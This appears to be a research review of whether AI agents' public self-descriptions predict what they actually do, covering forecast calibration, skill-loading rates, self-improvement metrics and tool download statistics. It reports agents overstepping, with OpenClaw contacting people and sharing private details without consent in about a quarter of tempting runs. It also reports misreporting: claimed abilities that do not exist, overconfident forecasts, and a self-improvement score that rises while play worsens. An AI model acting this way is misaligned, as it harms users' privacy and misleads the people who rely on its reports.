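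The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of conformity to others' opinions (sycophancy), a test of honesty about confidence, and a test of implicit bias. They ran each model under about 54 combinations of settings and instructions. The coefficients show whether a model's behavior changed along with its stated intentions or attitudes across these combinations, whereas Contreras compared different models.

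| Task | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

In the same session, the first three tasks averaged .40, close to the human figure. The best result from the broad Big Five personality traits on those tasks was .07. For implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Studies of people had led the researchers to expect this reversal. A self-description can therefore predict behavior even when taking it literally would be misleading.

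Separating the sessions removed the link for sycophancy but left most of it for honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues explain this with two reasons an agent's words and behavior can agree. One is a shared cause, such as a standing instruction to double-check bookings, which could lead an agent both to write that it double-checks them and to do so. The other is priming, in which the agent's own statement changes what it does next. An agent that has just written "I double-check every booking" may double-check the next one because the sentence is still in its input. Both produce agreement within a session, but only a shared cause should produce it when the statement is no longer in the agent's input.

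For sycophancy, the models described themselves fairly similarly in the two kinds of session (r = .59), but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other (r = −.02). This points to priming. Implicit bias was almost the same in both (r = .98), which fits a stable cause such as training.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that models' tool calls changed when researchers first asked them to assess their own abilities. Surveying agents about tools just before observing them could therefore prime them and change the behavior researchers want to measure.

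The favorable results also depend on a few models. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a significantly positive link between self-description and behavior in separate sessions. For Qwen 235B, the coefficient fell from .72 to −.14.

Giving the models personas didn't restore the link between self-description and behavior. When Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 character descriptions, self-descriptions became more consistent between sessions in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But in separate sessions, the coefficient for honesty fell from .53 to .38, and the one for sycophancy rose only from −.07 to .09. A persona can evidently make an agent's self-descriptions more consistent without making them more accurate.

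### Do agents know which tools they have?

An agent can't learn from its training which tools its operator has installed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that web search, for example, is a feature of a particular deployment, not of the model. The same model may have it in one product and lack it in another. The paper also reports that models claimed abilities they lacked, and it recommends that developers tell users outside the chat what an assistant can do.

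Agents also make this mistake when they try to act. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes agents that confidently select tools that are irrelevant or don't exist. It suggests that this is more likely when no suitable tool is available and the agent wrongly assumes the task is possible. These two works show that such errors happen, but not how often OpenClaw agents make them.

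An agent should describe itself more accurately when its harness lists its tools in its input, since it can copy the names. Even then, the list may not show what the tools can do for this operator. An agent with a trading tool might post "I can trade" even though its account only has permission to view prices.

### Forecasts of success

Forecasts can be wrong in two ways, which researchers measure separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. Discrimination is how well they separate tasks that the agent completes from tasks that it fails. Suppose two agents each try to book 20 meetings, and each succeeds with the same ten:

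| | Forecast for each success | Forecast for each failure | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 85% | 90% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A has perfect discrimination but is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Agent B is perfectly calibrated on average, but its forecasts don't help decide which bookings to check. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent A's AUROC is 1, and Agent B's is 0.5, the same as guessing.

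Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, running the same model as the agent that did the work, made one forecast before the work began and another after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
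|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 points | .62 | .58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 55 points | .53 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 34 points | .64 | .55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their discrimination was weak. Every model's discrimination was slightly worse after it saw the finished work, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

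Forecasts made during a task can become better calibrated without getting better at distinguishing successes from failures. A quarter of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average forecast of 58% for its chance of success, with an AUROC of .62. By the halfway point, it had become more doubtful both when it would go on to succeed and when it would fail. Its average forecast had dropped to 37%, much closer to the actual success rate of 27%, but its AUROC had fallen to .52.

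In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut had models forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. In another experiment, models could accept or decline nine jobs in turn, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Some, including Claude Sonnet models, learned to accept fewer jobs and earned more, but every model still overestimated its chances after seeing its own failures.

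Small models' forecasts of their own success can be especially unreliable. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their chance of success before attempting command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Both gave themselves an 88% chance on one task, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

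Newer models are overconfident too. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on 26 long engineering tasks. The agents could try their solutions on visible cases, but their final scores came from hidden ones. They overestimated their hidden-case scores by an average of 21 points. These scores were 18 points lower than their visible-case scores, so the agents may have assumed that their visible-case results would carry over.

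Agents can also underrate themselves. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of how long tasks would take were about three times the actual length. The estimates were still higher for longer tasks, so they could help a user rank tasks by length. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents' confidence, which can help rank cases but isn't a probability unless someone adjusts it against actual results.

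### What this predicts for Moltbook posts

Self-descriptions predicted behavior best under conditions that Moltbook posts usually lack. A claim like "I am good at scheduling" is broad, and the agent often writes it in a different session from its scheduling work. The operator may also have given the agent a persona, which could make it repeat the claim week after week whether or not it is true.

Broad claims like this should therefore be nearly useless for telling which agents schedule well. If a researcher tested 100 agents that make the claim and 100 that don't, all with the same model and calendar tools, the two groups would probably have similar success rates. This is an inference from questionnaires and benchmark tasks, since none of these studies compared what agents post on Moltbook with how they behave.

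More specific statements should predict behavior better. "I will load the calendar skill for tomorrow's meeting" specifies an action and a time. It might also influence the agent if the same session continues, or if the harness saves the statement to memory and shows it to the agent the next day. A forecast such as "this will definitely work" is probably too optimistic. One agent's forecasts may still indicate which of its tasks are harder, but comparing forecasts from different agents could be misleading, as with the two models that both predicted 88%.

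Operators' instructions could make posts more accurate than this suggests. If an operator tells an agent to use the calendar skill for every meeting, the instruction may affect both what the agent posts and what it does. But agents follow some instructions much better than others. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to search the web only after giving its first substantial answer, the share of tasks in which it did so rose from 4.3% to 37.2%. Telling it to cite sources throughout its answers raised that behavior only from 4.1% to 6.6%. An agent given either instruction could accurately post what its operator had told it to do and still fail to do it in most tasks.

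## Does an agent that has a tool use it, and does using it help?

Suppose an agent truthfully posts that it has a calendar skill, and it has the permissions to use it. The agent may still arrange meetings without opening the skill, or open it and book the wrong hour. It may also use the skill to book the right hour when it would have done so without it. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, mostly in laboratory tests of coding agents.

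### How an agent chooses a skill

Most harnesses load skills in stages (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*). At the start of a session, the harness gives the model only each skill's name and description. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full instructions and can then run any scripts that come with them. This keeps the model's input short even when an operator has installed dozens of skills.

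The agent also has to decide whether to read a skill before it has seen the procedure inside. It may never open a calendar skill described only as "Helps with planning", even if the skill has good advice on time zones. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 26.4% of a sample of skills on GitHub had no description, and another in which 46.3% of the listings in one marketplace shared a name with another listing.

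### How often agents load the skills they have

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurements. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour, and automatic tests check the results. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with suitable skills available and three times without. The instructions never named the skills, so the agents had to find them.

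Agents loaded at least one of a task's skills in about 73% of the runs where they could. The table shows some of the combinations:

| Model | Harness | Loaded a skill | Success, no skills available | Success, skills available | Success in runs that loaded a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99.2% | 46.8% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 92.0% | 51.5% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
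| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 90.4% | 36.0% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 54.0% | 33.8% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 74.3% | 42.1% | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 68.2% | 43.0% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenHands | 57.9% | 33.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 46.4% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 29.8% |

The harness can greatly affect how often a model loads skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro loaded them in 90.4% of runs in Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, but in only 54.0% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The difference was small for Claude Opus 4.7, which loaded skills slightly less often in its own developer's harness.

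The smart-contract study found even larger differences. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that often controls money. Gao and colleagues installed 83 auditing skills and had agents look for flaws in 40 real-world audit tasks, without telling them to use the skills. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, loaded skills in all 40 audits, while Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code loaded none. Gemini 3.5 Flash loaded skills in 13 audits and GLM-5.1 in three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in three harnesses and loaded skills in one of its 120 audits.

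Gao and colleagues conclude that the model matters much more than the harness, but they compared harnesses using only DeepSeek V4 Pro. It almost never loaded a skill in any of them, so the comparison had little chance of revealing a difference. The model also can't fully explain how often agents load skills, because DeepSeek V4 Pro loaded them in 69.3% of runs in SkillsBench, compared with 83.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, both in OpenHands.

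The number of skills may be part of the reason. Each SkillsBench task came with a few skills that suited it, while each auditing agent had 83 to choose from, many with overlapping subjects. But more choice doesn't always hurt. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), leading agents completed more tasks with a full catalog of tools than with only the tools each task required, although they processed much more text.

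A smaller test found a low rate with a different kind of skill. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) presents a program that turns an expert's public work into a skill. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent that had to decide for itself whether to load one of these skills did so in 5 of 16 runs. A file about how somebody thinks may look less useful to an agent than a procedure for the task.

### Rates in ordinary use

The SkillsBench rates may be too high for ordinary agents, because people chose skills to suit each task. If an operator asks an agent with a calendar skill, two email skills and a vaguely described travel skill to "sort out Thursday", it is much less obvious which skills the agent should load. On the other hand, operators can name a skill in a request, which SkillsBench deliberately avoided.

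Measuring the rate in ordinary use is also harder. An agent that loaded the calendar skill in 5% of its tasks last month could have used it exactly when it should, because most tasks have nothing to do with meetings. A trace records whether the agent loaded the skill, but someone has to judge whether each task called for it.

Lee and colleagues have designed an experiment to find out what makes agents overlook a relevant skill. They plan 20,400 runs with two models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. In each run, the agent works on a small web server and normally has one relevant skill and three irrelevant ones. They will repeat identical runs to measure how often the agent loads the relevant skill, then vary one or two things at a time, such as the detail in the description, the wording of the task, or the number of other skills (up to 140).

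Eight of the study's nine hypotheses are about loading. The ninth is that merely having a skill available changes what an agent does on tasks that don't call for it. The paper describes the design and has no results yet.

Even the baseline in this experiment won't estimate how often agents load skills in ordinary use. Before the main runs, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must load each relevant skill in 60 out of 60 trials, or the researchers will revise the skill or its task. An agent that loads a skill 95% of the time would pass this test less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Starting near 100% makes it easier to see what lowers the rate, but it also means starting with unusually easy choices.

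### Does loading a skill help?

Having a tool helps on average. In SkillsBench, access to skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Skills helped most when they supplied a specialized procedure. When asked to identify river stations at risk of flooding, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. Success rose to 68.5% with a skill that specified the method the US Geological Survey uses.

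These gains are probably larger than those from a typical marketplace skill, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 runs for that task, so some of these drops may be chance. Li and colleagues read the traces and found that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken.

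In three combinations, the agent wrote its own skills before each task and then worked with only those, and success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed mistakes stated confidently in them. An agent's announcement that it has written itself a new skill is therefore weak evidence that it has gained an ability. The podcast skill that an agent on Moltbook built with a family physician may be better, since the physician could try it and ask for changes.

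Comparing runs that loaded a skill with runs that didn't can understate the skill's benefit. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 57.3% of the runs in which it loaded a skill and, by subtraction, in about 49% of the others, a gap of 8 points. But making skills available raised its overall success rate by 20.6 points. It may have skipped the skills mainly on tasks it could already do, which would raise the success rate of the runs without them. Running the same tasks with and without skills available avoids this problem.

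Repeated runs also vary by chance. In the auditing study, GPT-5.5 in Codex found 79 of 120 known flaws without skills and 97 with them. Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 without skills and 64 with them available, although it never loaded one, so a change of two or three flaws probably means little.

### New skills without a new ability

Some agents build up their own skills, notes or code as they work. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, argue that researchers usually judge these agents by three signals: files accumulate, behavior changes and scores rise. They propose five properties to check instead. The calendar examples here are invented:

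| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact formation | A lasting file exists and feeds into the agent's decisions | The harness offers the calendar skill to the agent |
| Behavioral activation | The agent acts differently with the file, by more than chance | The agent now checks time zones before booking |
| Task-relation realization | The new actions serve the task better overall | More meetings are at the right hour |
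| Boundary-safe reuse | No other part of the system undoes an effect already achieved | An email skill doesn't move the meeting back |
| Capability extension | A later version adds benefits and keeps the old ones | An update handles weekly meetings and still gets time zones right |

On this account, a capability has formed once the agent's actions serve the task better and nothing else in the system undoes the improvement. Capability extension is about whether the agent then keeps improving.

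Ban and colleagues tested three methods of self-improvement on Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. A program can work out which moves are good in a given position, so the researchers didn't have to rely on a model's opinion. All three methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each showed all three of the usual signals.

**Reflexion** writes short lessons from past games and adds them to the model's input. The researchers tested six sets of lessons on 1,756 positions. The share of good moves rose from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%. This share is a product:

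share of good moves = share of legal moves × share of legal moves that are good

Without lessons, this was 0.498 × 0.160 = 0.080. With one set of lessons, it was 0.835 × 0.123 = 0.103. The model placed fewer stones on occupied points, but its legal moves were worse. The same happened with all six sets. The newly legal moves might have come in harder positions, so for two of the sets the researchers looked only at positions where the model moved legally both with and without lessons. It still did slightly worse with lessons.

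Ban and colleagues don't count making fewer illegal moves as forming a capability. It would also be reasonable to count it, since it makes a player more useful, just as an agent that sends fewer invalid calendar requests completes more bookings. But the agent would be wrong to post that it had learned better strategy.

Voyager writes skills as programs. It produced seven, along with a script that selects which one to consult. The finished system found good moves in 459 positions where an earlier version had failed, but failed in 73 where the earlier version had succeeded. It also learned to line up four stones with both ends open, a strong attacking formation, and did so in all 20 games against the strongest opponent, compared with none before.

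In all 20 of those games, Voyager reached a position where it could win with one move, but it missed the win and lost. Its opponent was also one move from winning, and Voyager's script checked for threats to block before it checked for wins. Voyager blocked one winning point, and the opponent won at another. The code for finding winning moves worked, but the script never reached it. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they show one fault repeating rather than 20 independent failures. The agent could still have truthfully posted that it had built seven working skills.

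The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) rewrites its own strategy code. One of its early versions found good moves in 522 positions where the original had failed, but failed in 139 where the original had succeeded. It took all 19 of its chances to win in one move and won 19 of 20 games. Ban and colleagues concluded from these results that a capability had formed. But the original had won all 20 games, so the better moves on test positions did not bring more wins.

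The next version in the main line gained no positions, lost 103 and won only nine games. The one after that lost another 29 positions and won no games, and the last version played almost identically. Yet the score that DGM used to guide its changes rose from 150.4 for its first new version to 312.6 for its last, so the agent would have seemed to be making excellent progress if judged by that score.

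These cases involve one game and one base model, and the researchers have not tested their explanation elsewhere. The results show that the usual signals can mislead, but not how often they do.

### Solved with a tool, or because of it?

A correct answer after a tool call doesn't mean the tool was necessary. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say what a glove in a photograph was made of. The agent wrote code that only displayed the original photograph again, then answered. A different model, which had no tools, answered correctly on its first try.

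The researchers studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that write code to edit images or do calculations. They compared each agent with the same model told not to write code, and with a separate model trained without tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% could also be solved by at least one of the comparison models. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

Counting a problem if either comparison model solved it is generous, because it gives the models without tools two chances. Comparing each agent only with its own model avoids this. The table covers the problems on which the agents called a tool:

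| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Using the tools corrected some wrong answers and made about as many right answers wrong. Guo and colleagues conclude that these agents learned more about how to call tools than about when a tool would change the answer.

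These were questions about images and mathematics, which a model can often answer without tools. Other tools carry out actions, and an agent can't put a meeting in a calendar without some way to change the calendar. But it might still book the meeting without the calendar skill, so a successful booking doesn't show that the skill helped.

An extra tool can also hinder an agent. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly revised their own harnesses after examining their failures on programming tasks. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11.1% to 22.2%. When the researchers first installed a tool for finding duplicated code, the agent started at the same 11.1% but ended at 9.3%. They report that the agent spent its revisions integrating the tool instead of writing the rules that helped, such as leaving test files alone.

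This was one small comparison, and it is unclear which tasks it used. The paper describes them as C++ tasks, but its main results give a different starting score for C++. The result shows that a tool can prevent an improvement the agent would otherwise have made, but not that the tool made the original agent worse, since both versions started at the same score.

In other cases, tools extend what an agent can do. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its own tools for puzzle games and used them to reach levels it could not reach without them. In another game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 17 tools, including several for planning routes, and was the only model to finish. Instructions can matter as much as the tools. In *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026), performance dropped when the researchers removed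 the skills that explained how to use a set of custom tools but left the tools in place.

### How well does OpenClaw do errands?

The tests so far used other harnesses. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested OpenClaw as installed, in a simulated world of businesses and people. The agent had to shop, make bookings and write to people, with realistic difficulties such as a discount that appears only on the cart page or a vendor who never replies. To grade each run, the researchers first checked what had happened in the simulated world, such as whether a booking existed for the right person.

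OpenClaw completed 131 of 312 runs, or 42%. Fo, a commercial assistant, completed 220 of 309, or 71%, which is 29 percentage points higher (95% interval 19 to 38). Three models with Fo's tools and only a one-sentence instruction completed between 50% and 64% of their runs.

The researchers work for Wajo, the company that makes Fo, so they had an interest in the result. OpenClaw also had fewer tools. For example, it had no list for tracking unfinished tasks, and it could reach Google services only through a command-line program. The researchers acknowledge that this explains part of the difference. Operators can add tools and skills to OpenClaw, so a well-equipped agent might do better.

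The 42% also comes from errands that the researchers deliberately made difficult. In separate tests where the user had clearly approved an action, OpenClaw carried it out correctly in 401 of 438 runs (92%), about the same as Fo. An OpenClaw agent's claim to have sent an approved message is therefore more believable than its claim to have handled a complicated return.

An agent can complete an errand and still do things the user would object to. In tests that tempted agents to overstep, OpenClaw did something the user had not agreed to in 46 of 174 runs (26%), compared with 10 of 172 (6%) for Fo. These actions included contacting people without permission and sharing private details. An agent that posts about a finished errand might leave them out.

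### Combining the rates

Suppose again that 80 of 100 agents that post about a skill have it. The 80 is invented, but SkillsBench provides measured rates for the other steps. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro loaded a skill in 54.0% of runs and succeeded in 68.7% of those. If all 100 agents used this model and harness and attempted one such task, the expected share that would have the skill, load it and succeed is

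0.80 × 0.540 × 0.687 = 0.30

or about 30 agents. With the rates for Gemini CLI, it would be 0.80 × 0.904 × 0.630 = 0.46, or 46 agents.

More agents than this would complete the task, because some succeed without loading the skill. In OpenHands, about 37 of the 100 agents would have the skill but not load it, and roughly 34% of these would succeed anyway. Another 20 agents wouldn't have the skill, and 33.8% of them would succeed. In total, about 49 of the 100 would succeed. But 34 would have succeeded if none had the skill, so the skill accounts for only about 15 extra successes.

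| Out of 100 agents that mention the skill | OpenHands | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Have it, load it and succeed | 30 | 46 |
| Succeed with or without it | 49 | 56 |
| Would succeed if no agent had it | 34 | 36 |
| Extra successes from the skill | 15 | 20 |

Each rate must again come from the agents or runs that passed the previous step. Gemini's overall success rate of 52.8% includes runs that didn't load a skill, so using it in the formula for OpenHands would wrongly give 23 agents instead of 30. Combining rates from different studies is risky for the same reason. For example, the agents that loaded skills in every smart-contract audit may have a very different success rate from Gemini's.

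Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer when the decisions aren't independent. Lee and colleagues give the example of a job that needs four skills, each of which the agent has a 60% chance of loading. If the decisions are independent, the agent loads all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But if they share a cause, such as a harness that sometimes fails to show any skill descriptions, the agent could load all four up to 60% of the time.

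The same problem affects estimates of how many agents ever use a skill. If each agent has an independent 54% chance of loading the skill on each task, 98% will have loaded it at least once after five tasks (1 − 0.46⁵). If instead 54% of agents always load it and the rest never do, the figure stays at 54% however many tasks they attempt. The second pattern is plausible, because in the smart-contract audits one setup loaded skills every time and three never did. Telling the two patterns apart requires traces from the same agents over several tasks.

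## What can logs, downloads and call counts show about many agents at once?

No organization holds traces from every deployed agent. To find out how many agents have a tool, use it or succeed with it, researchers rely on records that other people's software keeps for its own purposes, such as download counters and session logs. Each record observes a different step on the way from exposure to repeated success:

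| Record | What it counts | Who holds it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry listing | Tools and skills that somebody has published | Marketplaces and code-hosting sites | Perhaps nobody has installed them, and copies count separately |
| Download | Transfers of the files | Package registries and marketplaces | Automated transfers, stored copies and deliberate inflation |
| Install | Times an installer set up the tool or skill | Whoever runs the installer | Misses other ways to install, and users can opt out |
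| Tool call | Invocations during tasks | Operators, harness makers and model providers | Mostly private, and a call may contribute nothing |
| Result in an outside system | Changes such as a new calendar event | The service where the change happens | Rarely shows which agent or skill was responsible |

The records at the top are mostly public and cover many agents, but they show little about use. Tool calls and results are much better evidence, though outsiders can rarely get them.

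### A survey of published tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) surveyed 177,436 tools that developers had published on MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. To find the servers, Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub for projects with at least one star that mentioned "mcp server", and added servers from Smithery, an MCP registry. Stein then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code from the 73,338 candidates, which left 19,388 servers.

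Claude then classified each tool as a perception tool, which reads data, a reasoning tool, which analyzes it, or an action tool, which changes something outside the model. It also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations. The catalog's 18,796 tasks were too many for one prompt, so Claude chose one of 12 broad domains, then a group of tasks within it, and then a single task. Stein relies mainly on the broad domains, because the narrower choices were less reliable.

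Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning classified samples of 100 servers or 100 tools without seeing the model's answers:

| Classification | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task domain of a server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Task domain of a tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Narrow or general purpose | 72% | 0.3 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About two thirds of servers belong to one domain, software and IT, so raters would often agree on the domain by chance. This makes the 78% less impressive than it looks. The division into perception, reasoning and action is better supported.

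Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (20%) matched a package in either registry. These servers provided 42,498 of the tools.

### How the answer changes with the record

Software and IT tools make up 67% of the tools published, but servers that mainly offer such tools receive 90% of the downloads. Smithery also counts server uses, including uses of remote servers, which need no download. Stein's main text gives the software share on Smithery as 80%, but an appendix table gives 65% of server uses, or 75% after weighting by tools. This report's table compares servers on all three records, using the appendix figures for Smithery.

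| Task domain | Servers published | Downloads | Uses on Smithery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 68% | 90% | 65% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 7% | 3% | 23% |
| Art and culture | 4% | under 1% | 3% |

Science looks like a minor application of agents in the download data but the second largest in Smithery's usage data. Some of this difference may arise because the Smithery data cover only January to August 2025 and because the two services have different kinds of users. Stein takes the comparison as a sign that the download data slightly overrepresent developers.

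Action tools are 36% of the tools published and 65% of downloads. Their monthly share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end, which Stein attributes largely to tools that control a browser or a whole computer. But npm and PyPI count downloads of servers, not of tools, so Stein treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. This gives more weight to servers with many tools. Suppose a calendar server with two reading tools has 900 downloads, and a browser server with 20 action tools has 100. That would count as 1,800 uses of reading tools and 2,000 of action tools, so action tools would have 53% of "use" with only 10% of the downloads.

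Stein describes downloads as "a proxy for ecosystem interest rather than a direct measure of runtime execution". An agent that downloads a calendar server in January and calls it 500 times by June adds one download to the count. A test machine that reinstalls the server every night adds about 180 over the same period, even if it never books an appointment. The figures also leave out private copies of packages, stored installations and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein concludes that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out.

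Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On npm, the top 1%, just 13 servers, account for 79.3% of downloads, and on PyPI the top 1% account for 42.9%. If the model put one of the most popular servers in the wrong category, the totals could shift noticeably, even if it classified the thousands of others correctly.

Published tools can be an early sign. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025 respectively. Stein also found that the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A regulator could reasonably start asking questions on that evidence without knowing how many payments agents had made.

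The method becomes less informative as general-purpose tools spread. A payment tool has an obvious purpose, but a browser tool could be used to book a flight or read the news. Stein suggests also tracking published skills, because they describe particular kinds of work. He warns that the method would stop working if agents built their own tools as needed.

### What skill registries add

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, which listed 65,175 skills on 22 June 2026, almost twice as many as in March. These skills had 62.3 million downloads in total, and downloads were much less concentrated than on npm. The top 10% of skills received 46.93% of downloads, and the top 1% received 21.36%.

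The median skill on ClawHub had 515 downloads, and the less popular half averaged about 360 (18.79% of all downloads, spread over some 32,600 skills). Yet 77.86% of all listings had no stars and no comments. Hundreds of operators may have tried each obscure skill without leaving feedback, but crawlers, security scanners and mirror sites may also have downloaded nearly everything. If they did, a few hundred downloads would be no evidence that anybody uses a skill.

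Xiong and Zhang also tested whether downloads predicted which skills would still be on the marketplace later. In the March data, skills that stayed had fewer downloads than those that disappeared. In the June data they had more overall, but fewer among the older skills. The test has limits, since a skill can stay listed without being useful and 97.5% of the June skills were still there in July. Even so, downloads are a poor basis for predictions if their relationship to staying listed changes direction. The test excluded ClawHub's install counts because the reported figures are too low.

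Vercel, a software company, runs the skills.sh leaderboard, which ranks skills for many harnesses by installs. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) collected all 40,285 listings on 5 February 2026 and used a language model to sort them into 20 categories. Software engineering had 54.7% of the listings and about 50% of the installs, while web search had 1.4% of the listings and about 12% of the installs. These install shares come from multiplying the number of listings in each category by their average installs.

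On skills.sh, software makes up a slightly smaller share of installs than of listings, while among MCP servers it makes up a much larger share of downloads than of listings. A researcher who saw only one of these records could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what agents do outside programming. Ling and colleagues call installs a coarse proxy for adoption.

Listings can also multiply quickly without a comparable change in use. The leaderboard grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days, with 8,857 added on 25 January alone, as OpenClaw was becoming popular. Many were near copies of other listings.

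A listing doesn't reliably describe what a skill can do, either. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. A skill's author can list the tools it may use without asking permission, but only 770 of 6,061 skills listed any, and in 59% of those 770 the list understated what the skill's files could do. Nothing checks the list against the files. Marketplace counts also miss operators who get a skill's folder from a colleague, because installing a skill only requires copying its folder to where the agent looks for it.

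### Inflated counts and automated reinstalls

People have manipulated these counts from early on. The security researcher O'Reilly told the technology news site The Stack about raising a ClawHub skill's download count to over 4,000 as a demonstration. That is nearly eight times the median that Xiong and Zhang found in June. *Hijacking trust*, a report by the security company Silverfort, describes a flaw in ClawHub's download counter and explains that ClawHub puts the most downloaded skills first in its search results, so false downloads can lead to real ones. For example, an operator who searches for a Google Calendar skill may install the top result partly because somebody inflated its count.

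The skills.sh leaderboard had the same problem within days of opening, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. An AI agent now looks for suspicious patterns, such as installs that arrive evenly day and night, or a sudden rise with no announcement or discussion to explain it. After a person confirms a case, Vercel reduces the count or removes the skill from the ranking. Vercel also merges the counts of skills that have changed name or owner. These corrections probably make the counts more accurate, but they can also change a skill's total overnight without any change in installs.

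Real installs can inflate a count even when nobody intends to deceive. In a forum thread, Bekr (2026) asked for help after moving a set of popular skills to a new address. The creator of skills.sh agreed to merge the old and new counts as a favor. Bekr then installed the nine skills from the new address and asked colleagues to do the same, so that the skills would appear on the leaderboard.

According to the skills.sh *Privacy* page, each install event contains the names of the skill and the harness and a rough time. The site collects no prompts or tool calls, and users can turn the reporting off. It removes repeated installs only within an hour, so a machine that reinstalls a skill every day could still count 30 times in a month.

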